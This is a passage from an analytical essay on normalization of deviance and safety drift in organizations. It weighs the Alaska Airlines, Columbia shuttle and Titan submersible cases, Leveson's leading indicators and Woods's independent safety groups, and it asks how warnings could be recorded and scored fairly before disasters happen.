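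Elsewhere Dekker assumes that risk exists before the accident and that insiders miss it. Dekker and Pruchnicki (2014) describe the period before an accident as one of gradually increasing but "essentially unrecognised" risk. Dekker's 2004 discussion of Alaska Airlines explains why people fail to see it. The savings from a longer greasing interval are immediate and easy to measure, while the resulting loss of safety is hard to measure. He includes the regulator among those who could not see the problem, even though it was partly an outsider.

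This is a serious obstacle, but better record-keeping would have removed part of it. With a log of the play in each aircraft's jackscrew, the airline could have tracked wear in thousandths of an inch. The log would not have shown the exact chance of a crash, and readings from a crude measuring tool might have been too erratic to reveal a trend. But unreliable readings would also have been a reason not to extend the interval.

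The mildest reading, that people usually misjudge the facts, fits both the hindsight experiments and an early analysis of the shuttle program. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *CHALLENGER*, describe "fine-tuning", in which engineers and managers with partly conflicting goals keep adjusting a system as they learn from experience. Repeated success changes their beliefs about the chances of future success, while the fine-tuning reduces those chances.

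A run of safe flights, like the ferry company's sixty safe crossings, does little to correct a mistaken belief, so managers may grow more confident as the danger increases. On this account, the deviation is real while it is happening, and an observer who studied the changes themselves might notice what the flight record does not show.

Starbuck and Milliken also say that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure occurs. If that were always true, anyone who saw an organization fine-tuning could predict that it would eventually fail. But they studied the Challenger disaster, and a study of a failure would not include organizations that noticed the danger and stopped.

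### If only the outcome could settle the matter

Suppose two airlines grease their jackscrews on the same schedule, with the same evidence. One loses an aircraft, and the other retires its fleet a month before a jackscrew thread would have failed. If the outcome alone decides whether a practice was deviant, only the first airline was deviant, even though people at both knew and did the same things. This is awkward for anyone who defends a current practice by saying that deviance exists only after the outcome.

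If nobody can call a practice deviant until something breaks, nobody can call it sound in the meantime either. In 1999 critics of Alaska's schedule had no crash to point to, but its managers could not have used that to prove the schedule sound. Soundness would be even harder to establish than deviance, because a single crash would be enough to show deviance, while any number of safe flights could still be followed by a crash.

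Meanwhile the airline has to decide whether to keep flying. The outcome hasn't happened yet, so the airline has to use what it knows about wear, grease and the consequences of a failure. Someone making a warrant claim would use the same evidence.

### Whether Dekker's advice fits his theory

Dekker emphasizes how hard drift is to see, but he also offers a good deal of advice on seeing it. The 2004 article ends with a call for organizations to monitor how they adapt to scarcity and competition, and to learn to recognize the boundaries of safe operation. The last chapter of his 2011 book, *Drift into Failure*, discusses turning the five features of drift into "levers of influence".

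His 2013 chapter gives more practical suggestions. Managers should bring in people from other workplaces, because insiders stop noticing small steps. Managers should also ask staff to reflect on those steps, since small decisions are easier to reverse than large ones and people defend them less fiercely. They should feel uneasy when they are convinced that the business is running faster, better and cheaper. Regulators should work out where an organization's small steps might lead, as well as check whether it follows the rules.

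Dekker's advice makes sense only if a visitor from another workplace can see a change that insiders no longer notice. But he also says in the 2004 article that only hindsight, or an impossible "omniscient oversight", can link the side effects of people's decisions to actual risk. If he means that nobody can know which small step will end in a crash, this is compatible with his advice, because a visitor could still see that the greasing interval had grown and ask for the evidence behind it. The advice has no basis, however, if he means that nobody can tell beforehand whether a step raises the risk at all.

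The weaker reading of Dekker is more charitable and fits his concession about probabilities. On that reading, his work limits the forecast claim and barely affects the shift claim. It makes the warrant claim harder to establish but doesn't rule it out.

Dekker writes that all open systems are continually adrift inside their safety envelopes, and two of his five features, scarcity and small steps, are present in nearly every organization. A manager who follows his advice will therefore find drift almost everywhere. The advice gives managers a reason to look for drift but no way to tell which changes to reverse.

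### Woods on recognizing the pattern

David Woods, who studies human performance in complex systems at Ohio State University, is more confident that an organization can detect drift while it is happening. He gave his views to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Congressional staff later asked him how NASA should design a more effective safety office, and he answers them in *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012).

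Woods argues that such accidents follow a recurring pattern. Under pressure to produce, people first cut back on work that serves long-term goals such as safety, and the margin for error shrinks. Different groups each hold some of the evidence of this, so nobody revises the organization's assessment of its risks. Woods points out that investigators described this pattern at NASA in 2000, after a series of failed Mars missions, and that the Columbia Board described it again three years later. NASA therefore had an account of the pattern before Columbia's last flight, but it was about a different program, and someone would still have had to show that the shuttle program was following the same pattern.

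He agrees with the critics that the early evidence is poor. He writes that the first signs are always uncertain and easy to explain away. But he sees recognizing them as a skill, and compares it to weather forecasting. Researchers found that skilled forecasters begin a shift by searching for the day's unsettled weather and then keep following up small discrepancies, most of which turn out to be unimportant. Less skilled forecasters wait for problems to reach them. An organization that copied the skilled forecasters would have to accept many false alarms.

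Woods would give the job to a group that is partly independent of the organization it watches. Its money and leaders should come from outside the normal chain of command, so that managers cannot easily silence it. It also needs to take part in everyday decisions, or it will end up compiling statistics from a distance. He admits that independence and involvement conflict. Safety staff who question a plan pour "cold water" on it, and when managers then ask how to meet their targets safely, they often have nothing to offer, which he calls an "empty gun". He therefore wants the group to control enough resources to pay for solutions.

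Woods's proposal for an independent group directly answers the claim that insiders cannot see drift, because it changes who is looking and what they have to look at. But Woods reports no trial in which such a group detected drift that later proved dangerous, and he draws his pattern largely from organizations that had already failed. The group may also lose its independence. Dekker warns that regulators and operators can come to share the same view of what is risky, and Alaska's regulator had approved the longer intervals.

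Woods addresses the way standards shift at organizations like Alaska by recommending that the safety group control technical standards, waivers and the definition of an anomaly. Alaska could still have asked to extend its inspection interval from 5,000 hours to 9,550, but it would have needed approval from people who had nothing to gain from the savings, and they could have asked to see the wear records first.

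## Against what standard could deviance be measured in advance?

An independent safety group like the one Woods recommends would need a standard for judging whether a practice is deviant. Five kinds of standard can exist before anything goes wrong: written rules, the designers' original expectations, assumptions recorded when a system was approved, numerical limits that a machine can check, and the judgment of outsiders.

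### Written rules

Written rules are the easiest standard to apply, because anyone who can read the procedure and watch the work can look for differences. *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery* (Banja, 2010) advises health-care organizations on finding unsafe departures from recognized standards before staff come to see them as normal. Many industries go further and treat any departure as dangerous. *Rethinking the Role of Non-Compliance in Complex Operational Systems* (Slater, Nomoto and Steen, 2025) summarizes this assumption as "compliance equals safety; deviation equals risk".

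Work-to-rule shows what is wrong with that assumption. In this form of industrial action, workers do exactly what the rulebook requires and nothing more, and the work slows down or stops. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explains why in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). People who write instructions usually have a single task in mind, while the people following them have several tasks under way and meet conditions the writers could not foresee. Rasmussen concludes that people practically never follow rules to the letter, even in nuclear power plants. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann called a breach of formal expectations "functional illegality" when it helps the organization. According to *Scaling the social dynamics of useful rule breaking*, he thought that following every rule to the letter could push an organization toward collapse.

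Since departures are so common, an auditor learns more from a change in their frequency than from the fact that they occur. If nurses skipped a second check of drug doses 5 percent of the time two years ago and skip it 40 percent of the time now, the hospital's practice has shifted, whether or not the rule is a good one. But the auditor can show this only if someone measured the practice in the same way two years ago.

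People sometimes have good reason to ignore a rule. A factory's manual might tell operators to let a pump cool for ten minutes before restarting it. If the factory later buys a pump that does not overheat, and more operators skip the wait every year, the shift claim is true because practice has moved away from the manual. The warrant claim is still false, because the operators have a good reason to skip the wait. An auditor can recognize this only by finding out what the wait was for.

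Staff may be unable to explain why they depart from a rule. In *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, an interview study of community pharmacies, some staff broke procedures because they thought their own way was better. That belief could be tested and might be correct. But staff also copied their colleagues, often because they had no time to question them, and people can copy bad practices as easily as good ones.

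*Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) proposes that organizations continually monitor and adapt their rules. The factory would then delete the cooling period from its manual, and an auditor would learn more from the remaining departures. However, Alaska Airlines kept revising its greasing schedule too, so an organization that updates its rules needs to keep the old versions and record its reasons for each change.

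### Rasmussen's boundary and the spread of tolerated violations

Ideally, an auditor would measure how close an organization is to an accident. Rasmussen models this as the organization's distance from one of three boundaries. Beyond the first it fails economically, beyond the second its staff have an unacceptable workload, and beyond the third it can no longer work safely. People keep trying small variations in how they work. Because managers push for efficiency and workers look for ways to save effort, these variations tend to move the organization toward the safety boundary. Safety campaigns push it away from that boundary.

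Rasmussen applies this to a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People in different parts of the shipping company had made separate decisions about such things as passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to save money, and none could easily see how their decisions combined with the others' to make an accident possible.

Rasmussen's model predicts the direction of movement but does not locate the boundary. His diagram separates the real boundary from the one people perceive. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an online introduction to the model, explains that accidents are too rare to show exactly where the boundary lies and that it can move when the organization or its technology changes. An auditor therefore needs another standard for measuring deviance.

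In 2006 the French safety researcher René Amalberti and colleagues used Rasmussen's model to explain how violations spread in health care. As English and Vincent (2026) summarize it in *Is it safe to conduct interventional research?*, staff always depart from written procedures in small ways. They do so more often when they have too little time or too few colleagues, and the departures become accepted workarounds. Managers may tolerate or even encourage these workarounds because they help get the work done. *Safer Healthcare* (Vincent and Amalberti, 2016) calls this state the "illegal normal".

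If the pressure eases, staff may return to good practice. If the pressure continues and nobody sees harm, perhaps because nobody is measuring it, larger departures begin to seem acceptable too. Eventually staff may enter what Amalberti and colleagues call the "forbidden space", where they clearly violate the limits of acceptable practice and put patients in immediate danger.

English and Vincent think this name is unfair to staff in poorly resourced hospitals, who may have to work in such conditions all the time. They give the example of a junior clinician treating a child with life-threatening anemia from malaria when the hospital has run out of screened blood. The clinician must either give unscreened blood or withhold the transfusion. Giving the unscreened blood breaks a rule, but it may be better for the child.

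They propose five zones instead, illustrated with examples from newborn units:

- **Zone 1:** Staff provide the best accepted care, with minor departures.
- **Zone 2:** Staff plan departures that they judge to carry little risk, such as temporarily checking stable babies less often under agreed criteria.
- **Zone 3:** Staff miss scheduled checks on severely ill babies.
- **Zone 4:** Staff treat babies without properly checking their identity.
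- **Zone 5:** Normal care breaks down, and babies share incubators.

An inspector could use these descriptions to assess a ward before any baby came to harm, and visit again later to see whether the ward had moved between zones. But English and Vincent offer the descriptions as a conceptual guide, and report no test of whether different inspectors would place the same ward in the same zone.

### The original design expectation

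Comparing performance with the designers' expectations can reveal a problem that staff have stopped noticing. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, recalls that after the Columbia accident, the shuttle program manager explained NASA's attitude to repeated foam strikes by saying, "We were comfortable with it," even though the design specifications prohibited foam loss.

This standard is more precise when designers stated their expectation as a number. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives the example of the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787. Engineers had assumed one dangerous event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000. If the assumption had been correct, the chance of at least two events so soon would have been about 1 in 74,000. The two events showed, without a crash, that the estimate was almost certainly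 wrong, and regulators grounded the aircraft.

This comparison requires both the design documents and the operating records, so manufacturers, operators and regulators are best placed to make it. But the original expectation may have been mistaken. Designers who know little about how a part will behave may set a much stricter limit than necessary, and later experience can justify relaxing it.

This problem is worse for a new technology because it has no settled norms. Rasmussen notes that technology changes faster than management structures, and that laws change even more slowly. Engineers with little experience of a system's normal performance may not know whether a surprising result signals danger or is a harmless feature of the system.

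Before a group starts using a technology, it can write down what it expects and what result would make it stop. AI companies' safety frameworks can serve this purpose. The first limits may be little more than guesses, but once they are written and dated, anyone can see whether the group later relaxes them.

### Leveson's recorded assumptions

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, wants organizations to record why they consider a system safe and check whether those reasons still hold. She calls a warning that a safety assumption has failed or is weakening a "leading indicator". Collecting more data isn't enough. Just before the Columbia accident, the shuttle program was collecting 600 measures a month, and according to Leveson, none of them helped predict the loss.

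Her method has five main steps:

1. **Write down the assumptions on which safety rests.** The designers of TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, assumed that there would be at most 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. They expected traffic to stay within that limit for two decades.
2. **Ask whether each assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime.** Leveson avoids estimating exact probabilities, because she has investigated many accidents whose causes people had dismissed as too unlikely.
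3. **Attach a check to each vulnerable assumption.** The plan must specify how and when someone will carry it out.
4. **Decide beforehand what to do if the check fails.** Someone must be responsible for acting, and Leveson suggests that this may need to be an independent organization.
5. **Review the list regularly.** If an accident occurs without warning, investigators should find out why the indicators missed it.

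Leveson applies the method to the Independent Technical Authority, which NASA created after Columbia to make technical safety decisions independently of cost and schedule. Any waiver of a technical requirement needed its approval. The arrangement rested on the assumption that engineers would seek this approval, but they might start working around the Authority if reviews took too long. Leveson therefore proposes tracking review times and, if they rise significantly, finding out why and changing the process to shorten them.

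Suppose reviews take an average of ten days at first, and NASA decides in advance to investigate if the average exceeds fifteen. Two years later, the average reaches sixteen. No one has yet bypassed the Authority or damaged a shuttle, but the average has passed the limit, so NASA must investigate. A fixed limit catches the increase however gradually it happens.

Checking an assumption is useful only if the result reaches the people making decisions. Leveson reports that, many years before Challenger's last flight, tests had disproved the assumption that the boosters' two O-rings would fail independently, but nobody had recorded this in the database at the NASA center where the launch decision was made.

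The method also can't monitor an assumption nobody has thought of, and long lists can be hard to manage. An early version applied to the Technical Authority produced 250 potential risks, although most did not need continual assessment. Researchers used a related method at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Its managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. This suggests that the approach can produce indicators people find useful, but it doesn't show that those indicators prevent accidents. Leveson describes her experience with TCAS as anecdotal and calls for more careful evaluation.

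### Numerical limits

After studying NASA, Vaughan did field work among air traffic controllers and compared the two settings. Controllers must keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, so a violation is visible at once. If the minimum is five nautical miles, two aircraft 4.5 miles apart at the same altitude have violated it, even if neither pilot feels in danger, and a computer can detect this from their positions. NASA's booster engineers, by contrast, reset their standard as they accepted new damage.

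Part of the difference is that controllers handle many similar flights, whereas shuttle launches were rare. An organization with an unfamiliar technology may not know what to measure or where to set the limit.

Even in air traffic control, a numerical limit can miss important changes. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. The Swiss center handling them was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had not done so at night. Maintenance work had also disabled an audible collision warning without the controller's knowledge. Measuring the distance between aircraft on earlier nights would not have revealed the staffing problem.

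The safety of TCAS depended on pilots obeying its instructions even if a controller told them otherwise. Leveson reports that the airline involved had long failed to train its pilots to do this, and that apparently nobody had taken responsibility for checking. A check of staffing or training records could have exposed either problem earlier than a separation alarm, which sounds only when aircraft are already too close or about to be.

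People can also change the limit. Before the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, the Union Carbide chemical plant stopped using the refrigeration unit that kept a toxic chemical cool. It then raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, which removed the chance of an early warning. An automatic check is therefore more trustworthy if someone outside the operation must approve and record any change to the limit.

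### The judgment of outsiders

A newcomer may notice what everyone else takes for granted. Vincent and Amalberti describe the "sudden shock of recognition" that clinicians can feel when they join a unit with very different standards. Patients can also notice problems, and *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* proposes using their views to identify drift.

But newcomers soon learn to fit in. Some temporary pharmacists in the interview study worked in several pharmacies and could have compared them. They often found it easier to follow local practice than to read each company's procedures.

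Outsiders may also mistake a difference between organizations for a decline in one of them. A nurse from a well-staffed hospital, for example, might be shocked by a poorer one that has been improving for years.

Other outsiders may like the dangerous practice. Before the cruise ship *Costa Concordia* struck rocks off the Italian island of Giglio in 2012, killing 32 people, its operator's ships regularly sailed close to shore to greet residents. The island's mayor had written to one captain to thank him for the "unequalled spectacle".

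Even a well-informed outsider may have no power to change anything. Two years before the Bhopal disaster, an audit found that many of the plant's safety devices were inadequate or did not work. It also identified most of the practices that led directly to the accident, but Union Carbide did not make sure the plant corrected them.

### What the yardsticks can establish

| Yardstick | Evidence for a shift claim | What the warrant claim still needs |
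|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Staff depart from it more often than before | Whether the rule still serves its purpose |
| Design expectation | The group now accepts performance that the designers ruled out | Whether the original expectation was sound |
| Recorded assumption | The group carries on after a reason for thinking the system safe has failed | Whether another good reason has replaced it |
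| Numerical limit | The group tolerates breaches or has relaxed the limit | What evidence supported the old and new limits |
| Outsiders' judgment | The same practice would have shocked earlier observers | Whether the outsiders' standard suits local conditions |

The first four standards can support the claim that a shift has occurred if someone has kept dated records. Outsiders usually need such records too, because they cannot see a change over time in a single visit.

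None of the five can establish the warrant claim alone. The ferry with the tested hull and the ferry with the untested one look identical when measured against the old wind limit. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel even argues that changes in working practice are normally a "drift to success", as people learn to cope with uncertainty.

Recorded assumptions come closest to providing a standard for measuring deviance in advance, because they preserve the original reasons for thinking the system safe. For example, if air traffic becomes denser than the designers of the collision-avoidance system TCAS assumed, their safety argument no longer covers current conditions. The system might still be safe in heavier traffic, but engineers would need new calculations or tests to show that.

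## Has anyone diagnosed it correctly before a disaster?

Experts put at least partly correct diagnoses in writing before the shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003 and before the submersible *Titan* imploded in June 2023. Hindsight could not have shaped the wording of these documents, because they predate the disasters. But it can still influence which documents people go back and read, so judging these warnings also requires looking at warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

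### The shuttle review of 2000

In July 1999 a shuttle flight had two serious faults on its way to orbit. A damaged wire short-circuited and disabled one controller on each of two engines. In one engine, a pin that engineers had put in a liquid-oxygen injector came loose and pierced three coolant tubes, causing a fuel leak. Backup systems worked, and the flight ended safely. NASA then asked Henry McDonald, the director of its Ames Research Center, to lead a team of NASA, contractor and military experts in reviewing how it maintained the shuttles.

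NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (7 March 2000) warned of "success-engendered safety optimism". Its main example was the pins, which had come loose 19 times before the 1999 flight without rupturing a nozzle. Engineers had come to treat pinning as a standard repair that needed no test firing. Like the ferry company's sixty safe crossings, those 19 harmless cases were weak evidence of safety. The reviewers told the program to guard against the tendency to "accept risk solely because of prior success".

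The team made both a shift claim and a warrant claim, using NASA's own standards. Using untested pins broke the program's rule to "fly what you test / test what you fly". The program had also cut its independent safety staff, dropped many government inspections and allowed more wear. The reviewers called this an erosion of critical safety processes and blamed it mainly on budget and staff cuts.

They did not forecast a disaster. When the program asked whether the next shuttle should fly, they said the flight should carry less risk than the one in July, and judged that repairs and inspections had achieved this. NASA responded that the report "fully endorsed" further flights once the agency had dealt with the immediate recommendations. The agency also strengthened quality assurance at the launch site.

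The reviewers' examples of misplaced comfort were engine pins and wiring, but foam from the external fuel tank destroyed Columbia. The team had little time, so it concentrated on the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carries the crew. It listed the external tank among the systems it had not examined in depth and suggested that another independent group might need to review them.

After the accident, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's summary, as published by Spaceflight Now, criticized "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices". The Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) also found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. McDonald's team had described the same faulty reasoning three years earlier, but about other parts of the shuttle.

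### Blomberg's testimony

Richard Blomberg had just finished his term as chair of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent body that reviews NASA's safety, when he testified to a House subcommittee on 18 April 2002. In *Statement of Richard Blomberg, Former Chair, Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel*, he said that in almost 15 years with the panel he had "never been as concerned for Space Shuttle safety". He thought NASA was "planting the seeds for future danger" by putting off planned safety upgrades, leaving old launch equipment unrepaired and losing experienced staff.

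Blomberg judged the shuttle program against what it would need to keep flying safely into the 2020s. He made a shift claim about investment and a warrant claim about the budget, which he said could not even maintain the current level of risk, and he forecast that the risk would "inevitably" rise. But he said safety had not yet been compromised, and his concern was not for "the present flight or the next or perhaps the one after that".

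NASA officials told the same hearing that safety was their top priority, according to *Congress criticizes NASA on shuttle safety* (2002). The report said that the next flight, "and perhaps many after that", would be safe, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers urged to spend funds to keep shuttle safe* (2002). Columbia's last launch was the fourth after the flight in orbit at the time.

The accident was therefore consistent with Blomberg's forecast but did little to confirm it. He gave no date or probability, so a loss in 2010 would have fitted equally well. He expected the danger to come mainly from ageing parts and lost skills, and did not mention foam. NASA used a new external tank on every flight, so the shuttle's age does not readily explain why the tank's foam broke off. His wider complaint, that NASA was running the shuttle with too few resources, is closer to the Board's findings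 about the organization.

### Lochridge's inspection of the *Titan*

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, built the submersible *Titan* to take paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 meters down. The middle of its hull was a carbon-fiber cylinder glued to titanium ends. The *Titan* imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard, including the company's chief executive, Stockton Rush.

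Five years earlier, OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, had inspected the first version of the submersible. His quality-control report, dated 18 January 2018, described "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" (separated layers and small voids) in pieces cut from the ends of the hull. He warned of "potential inter-laminar fatigue due to pressure cycling", meaning that repeated dives could weaken the bond between layers.

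His evidence was indirect. A coating hid the outside of the hull, and he acknowledged that manufacturers cut off the ends because they expect some voids there. He therefore asked OceanGate to scan the hull and its glued joints before anyone dived in it, as the company had originally planned. He was making both a shift claim, that OceanGate had dropped its own planned test, and a warrant claim, that without the test nobody knew whether the hull was sound. He forecast only that fatigue was a risk.

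The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes OceanGate's response. Lochridge argued for more testing at a two-hour meeting with Rush and other managers on 19 January. OceanGate fired him four days later, saying in its letter that he and Rush had reached an impasse over the hull. He complained to OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, and OceanGate sued him. OSHA, which had a backlog, never began its investigation, and Lochridge withdrew the complaint that December. According to court records reported by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, OceanGate said that Lochridge was not an engineer and that listening for damage with acoustic sensors was better than the tests he wanted.

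Events soon supported his concern about that hull. In April 2019 an experienced submersible pilot heard sounds like gunshots during a deep dive in the *Titan*. He wrote to Rush that the sounds suggested a defect in one area of the hull, and asked, "what are your go/no-go criteria?" Rush replied that he planned up to five more dives, but the part of his reply that the U.S. Coast Guard quotes includes no criteria. OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve that summer's *Titanic* expedition. On 29 May another pilot found a crack about four feet long behind the hull's lining. Rush told a reporter that tests later that year had shown signs of fatigue from repeated dives, and OceanGate retired the hull.

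Five people died in a second hull, which Lochridge had not inspected. A different company made its carbon-fiber section by a different process, and OceanGate reused the titanium ends. At the end of the *Titan*'s 80th dive, in July 2022, people inside and on the surface heard a loud bang. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated at that moment. Investigators at the NTSB (2025), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, also thought this was likely, according to Popular Science's *OceanGate's 'Titan' went on 7 dives with a damaged hull before implosion*. The Coast Guard thought the weakened hull had most likely buckled on the final dive, though some debris suggested that a glued joint had failed.

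Lochridge had therefore named the kind of damage that probably led to the deaths, and had also asked for a test of the joints. But his report listed 26 components that needed attention, including missing bolts and flooring that gave off toxic gas when burned, and a long list is more likely to include a correct warning by chance. Two facts count against chance here: he discussed the hull separately, with photographs, and the company's own letter shows that his argument with Rush was about the hull.

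OceanGate was partly right about its sensors, which recorded that the second hull responded differently to pressure after the 80th dive. But staff plotted the hull's strain against time, which hid the change. Investigators saw it at once when they plotted strain against depth. Rush decided the bang was only the submersible shifting in its frame, and the dives continued. This is a clearer case of normalization of deviance than anything in Lochridge's report, because the company accepted a sign of damage that its monitoring was supposed to catch.

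### The specialists' letter

On 27 March 2018, a group of submersible specialists wrote a letter to Rush. The Coast Guard catalogued it as a letter from the Marine Technology Society (2018), an ocean-technology association. The association never formally sent it, but Rush received a draft. The Coast Guard counts more than 20 signatories, while the Honolulu Star-Advertiser counts 38.

The specialists measured OceanGate against the safety rules of DNV-GL, an organization that sets technical standards for vessels and checks whether vessels meet them. OceanGate advertised that the *Titan* would meet or exceed those standards, but it did not seem to intend to follow the rules. The specialists accepted prototype testing as a valid way to prove a new design, but they wanted DNV-GL or a similar body to review and witness the tests.

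This was a warrant claim, since the specialists thought OceanGate's own testing could not justify carrying passengers. They made no clear shift claim. OceanGate had rejected outside certification from an early stage, like the ferry operator who sailed in 40-knot winds from the first day of business. The specialists named no defect in the hull and forecast only that the company's approach could lead to "negative outcomes (from minor to catastrophic)", which almost any mishap would have fulfilled.

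Rush phoned the chairman of the association's submersible committee to complain, and OceanGate never obtained certification. The U.S. Coast Guard later concluded that the lack of outside oversight had helped Rush ignore inspections, data analysis and maintenance. The specialists had recognized that outside oversight was missing, but they had not identified the fault it might have caught.

### Warnings that no disaster followed

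In *Blind Trust* (1986), the airline pilot John Nance warned that deregulation had put the safety of US airlines at risk. Since 1978 airlines had been free to compete on fares, which gave them a reason to cut costs. But over the next two decades US airlines averaged fewer fatal crashes per flight than before deregulation, which suggests that deregulation had not made flying much more dangerous overall.

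The record counts against a forecast of more frequent crashes, but Nance could still have been right that safety margins were shrinking. Better aircraft, training and collision-warning systems could have reduced accidents even while some airlines cut back on maintenance. Testing whether margins shrank would require maintenance and staffing records from before and after 1978.

In August 2003, the Columbia Board also warned that it had "no confidence" that NASA could fly the shuttle safely for more than a few years on renewed vigilance alone, the journalist Graham Warwick reported. NASA flew the shuttle until 2011 without losing another crew, but it did more than stay vigilant. It changed the external tank and began inspecting the shuttle for damage in orbit. The safe flights therefore cannot show whether the Board was right about relying on vigilance alone.

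Similarly, NASA never lost a shuttle to the pins or wiring that worried McDonald's team. By the time the team finished its report, NASA had inspected and repaired the wiring, and the engines due to fly next had no pinned injectors. It would be unfair to the reviewers to count those warnings as false alarms, because NASA had reduced the danger.

One of the *Titan* warnings was about a part that did not cause the accident. Kemper Engineering Services' *Summary of preliminary findings regarding OceanGate and loss the Titan Submersible* (2024) describes the firm's free analysis of the submersible's acrylic window. In January 2018 OceanGate received the finding that the window was likely to fail after several full-depth dives. The engineers called the analysis preliminary because it left out factors such as temperature and the slow deformation of acrylic under load.

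The Jerusalem Post reports that the window was rated for 650 meters, so dives to 3,800 meters took it to almost six times its rated depth. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that the hull failed first. The engineers still had good reason to question the window, which might have failed on a later dive. If the window had failed first, the report about it might now be the most famous warning about the *Titan*, and Lochridge's concern about the hull might look like the false alarm.

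### Why remembered warnings mislead

While rescuers were still searching for the *Titan*, Michigan Public (2023) reported that several old complaints about OceanGate had "resurfaced this week". Similarly, nine days after Columbia broke up, the Los Angeles Times featured Blomberg's earlier testimony in *This Time, Space Shuttle Concerns Will Be Heard*. Reporters had good reason to look for these documents, but they looked because a disaster had happened, and few people search the files of a submersible company that retired its vessel without an accident.

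Suppose inspectors review 200 companies and warn 40 of them that their safety is eroding. Over the next ten years, 6 of those 40 have a disaster, and so do 8 of the other 160. Reporters who investigate the 14 disasters will find six warnings that seem to have come true and no false alarms. The full record shows that 34 warnings came to nothing and that the inspectors missed eight disasters. Fifteen percent of the warned companies had a disaster, compared with 5 percent of the others, so the warnings were informative, but nobody could learn this from the six remembered warnings alone.

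Successful warnings are also easy to forget. In 2019 OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve the expedition to the *Titanic*, and the first hull never went there. The company blamed the cancellation on its support ship and did not tell its customers about the crack in the hull. If OceanGate had then given up on carbon fiber, hardly anyone would know that its engineer had been right.

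Memory can make a warning sound more certain than it was. By the time of the Coast Guard's hearing, Lochridge recalled knowing that the hull would fail, according to The Jerusalem Post. In 2018 he had written that a scan would show whether the hull was intact or might have deficiencies. He may have been more certain in private than on paper, but only the written warning can be dated to before the disaster.

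### What a fair test would need

In a fair test, reviewers would record their diagnoses in a register before they knew the outcome, and researchers would score every diagnosis, whether or not a disaster followed. The register would have to include the organizations that reviewers found sound, so that researchers could compare accident rates and count the disasters that reviewers missed.

NASA's advisory panel came close to keeping such a register, because it published dated findings every year. McDonald's team reprinted those from 1989 to 1998 as an appendix. A researcher could check how many of the problems were real and whether NASA fixed them. But one program cannot test disaster forecasts well, since only two of the shuttle's 135 missions ended in the loss of a crew. The register would need to cover many organizations, perhaps including AI companies such as OpenAI, whose staff have also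 raised warnings.

Each entry should state the three claims separately, because researchers would score them differently. Lochridge's concerns about the hull could have become an entry like this:

- **Shift:** OceanGate planned to scan the hull and its joints before crewed dives, and has dropped the plan. Anyone with the company's records could check this the same day.
- **Warrant:** No test result shows that the hull can survive repeated dives to 4,000 meters. Outside engineers could judge this from the 2018 files without being told what happened to the *Titan*.
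- **Forecast:** There is a 60 percent chance that inspectors will find cracks or separated layers within the first 50 dives.

Lochridge gave no number, so the 60 percent is invented. A single result could not show whether 60 percent was right, but researchers could check whether about 60 percent of all forecasts given that probability came true. Forecasting damage rather than deaths would also give them results sooner and more often. The crack in the first hull would have settled this forecast in May 2019, four years before anyone died.

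The register should also record how the organization responded, so that researchers don't count the absence of an accident against someone whose warning led to a repair or retirement of the equipment. If OceanGate had scanned the hull, found separated layers and scrapped it before the first dive, the forecast about the first 50 dives could not have come true.

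## How often do the signs of drift appear without a disaster?

To learn whether drift predicts disasters, researchers need to know how often it occurs in organizations that never have one. Suppose they investigate 20 ferry sinkings and find that 18 of the companies had relaxed their wind limits. If nine in ten of all ferry companies relax their limits, the researchers should expect to find 18 out of 20, and a relaxed limit doesn't help predict a sinking. If only one company in ten does so, a relaxed limit is a serious warning. The researchers can't learn which is true by studying only the sinkings, however carefully they do it. Warnings remembered after a disaster mislead for the same reason, because they don't show how often similar warnings occur without one.

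### What researchers have studied

Most research on normalization of deviance has this gap. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, searched four databases for papers on the subject in high-risk industries such as transport, health care, and oil and gas. They began with 147 papers and kept 33. The papers they dropped included 20 whose full text they could not get and four that discussed only the shuttle disasters.

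They sorted relevant passages from the papers into seven themes:

- growing used to a risk
- pressure to produce
- badly designed procedures or workplaces
- leadership
- culture
- a lack of bad consequences
- how the organization responds to early signs

Sedlar and colleagues then linked the themes into a cycle in which each shortcut that causes no harm makes the next seem safer, until someone intervenes or a serious loss occurs. They call this model preliminary and untested, and only one of them coded the passages.

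Going by their list's descriptions of the evidence, 12 of the 33 papers began from an accident, a failure or a set of injury claims. Another 15 were conceptual articles or literature reviews, and two were collections of cases whose origin is unclear. Only four examined ordinary work. None of the descriptions mentions a comparison of accident rates between organizations with and without signs of drift. The literature can therefore suggest how normalization happens, but can't show how often it ends in disaster.

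The studies of ordinary work found familiar signs of drift. In one study, train drivers on some journeys routinely passed caution signals without ever reaching a clear one, and had come to discount them. This was normal for these drivers, though an investigator would probably list it among the causes after a collision.

### Skipped checks in business aviation

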